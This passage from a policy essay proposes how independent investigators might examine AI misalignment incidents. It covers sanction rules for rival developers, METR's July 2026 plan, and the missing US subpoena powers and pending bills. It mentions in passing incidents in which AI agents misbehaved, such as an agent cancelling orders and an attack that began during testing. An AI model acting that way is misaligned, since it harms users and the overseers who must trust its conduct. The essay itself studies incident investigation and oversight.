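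Keeping Boeing as a party was shrewd, because the company lost the benefits of the agreement but still had to obey it. The same penalty would hurt a rival much less, because losing access does Corvane almost no harm once its engineer has read the evidence. The rivals' undertakings should therefore also set a sum payable for any breach and let the investigator publicise the breach. With the affected developer, though, an investigator without subpoena power has to be more careful, because after a severe punishment the investigator may never see another record.

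| What goes wrong | Sign | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaks to the press | An article contains wording that appeared in only one person's copy | End that person's access, keep them bound by the terms and publish the breach |
| An answer is broader than the question | An engineer asked about one training stage comments on the company's safety culture or calls for a pause | Disregard the extra material, and replace the engineer if it happens again |
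| Agreement comes too fast | Separate answers arrive close together with the same reasoning or phrases | Count them as one; if the companies conferred, exclude both and tell the antitrust lawyer |
| A rival's product uses the findings | The rival launches a similar fix, or cites the inquiry in its advertising, before publication | Compare the product with the rival's sealed description, claim the agreed sum if it breached the terms, and bar it from later inquiries |
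| Someone offers an investigator or expert a job | The person reports an approach, or the investigator learns of one they hid | The person stands aside and a colleague repeats their work; bar the company if it was trying to influence the result |

Only the leak resembles what Boeing did, and the sanctions for the rest adapt the NTSB's approach. None of the signs is proof. Two good engineers may agree quickly because the answer is obvious, and a rival may have started work on its fix long before the incident. The investigator should ask for an explanation before imposing a sanction, except after a leak, when cutting off access at once prevents further damage and is easy to reverse. Small, harmless differences between the copies make a leak easier to trace.

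### METR's proposals

METR published its own plan, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, on 28 July 2026. METR wants companies to log incidents routinely and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder, those researchers would need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models themselves to see whether the behaviour recurs. METR also suggests a narrower first investigation to give the public basic facts sooner, as the Halvern investigator's day 9 statement does.

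METR would examine training more closely than the Halvern inquiry does. Its researchers would use a model to search the training data and count similar incidents. They might also remove part of the data, train again and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Comparing two saved versions, as the Halvern evaluator does, takes fewer resources and identifies the training stage responsible, but it can't show which part of that stage caused the behaviour.

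METR also asks whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. The twelve questions omit both, and leaving out the one about fixes is serious. For example, Halvern could add a fourth choice to the form, which would make the records more accurate without stopping the agent from cancelling orders. An investigator with another month should ask both.

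With the access METR wants, independent researchers might answer questions 10 and 11 without help from rivals. They may also have more people to do it. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to investigate incidents. Question 12 would still require rivals' help, because only Corvane and Tilden have records of their own detection times.

### Missing legal powers

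METR's plan and the Halvern inquiry both depend on the developer's cooperation. NTSB investigators don't need cooperation because federal law lets them enter an accident site, inspect the relevant records and issue subpoenas. No American body has comparable powers to establish the cause of an AI incident.

Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that the government's AI testing centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. The centre would also be a questionable choice to lead an inquiry. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that White House officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

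Other public bodies can compel records. In October the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. But the FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law and does not have to publish an explanation of what went wrong. Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, but a letter from a single member has no legal force. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested. None of these routes would let an investigator enter a developer's offices and run its models without a criminal search warrant.

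According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Even if every developer complies, officials will learn that an incident happened but won't gain a right to examine the evidence.

Several bills would change part of this, though none had become law by late November 2026:

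- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and would let the department order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers only systems offered to other parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model, would probably not have counted.
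- The FRONTIER Act deals with outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas, though one of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.
- The ROOT CAUSE Act's investigations board would be the closest to an NTSB for AI. Its members would have to vote by majority to start an investigation, and the bill includes rules on access to information, but the board would have no enforcement power, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Senator Markey's rival bill would give its board subpoenas.
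- Anthropic's draft bill would require an outside evaluator to warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours of an imminent catastrophe, and a judge would decide whether to stop the model's release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Two postponed operations would fall far short.

Until Congress grants such powers, the best substitute is an agreement that each developer signs before it has an incident. The agreement should commit the developer to preserving models and logs, admitting named investigators to its offices and letting them run the models involved. A company is more likely to accept those terms while it expects the next inquiry to be about another company.
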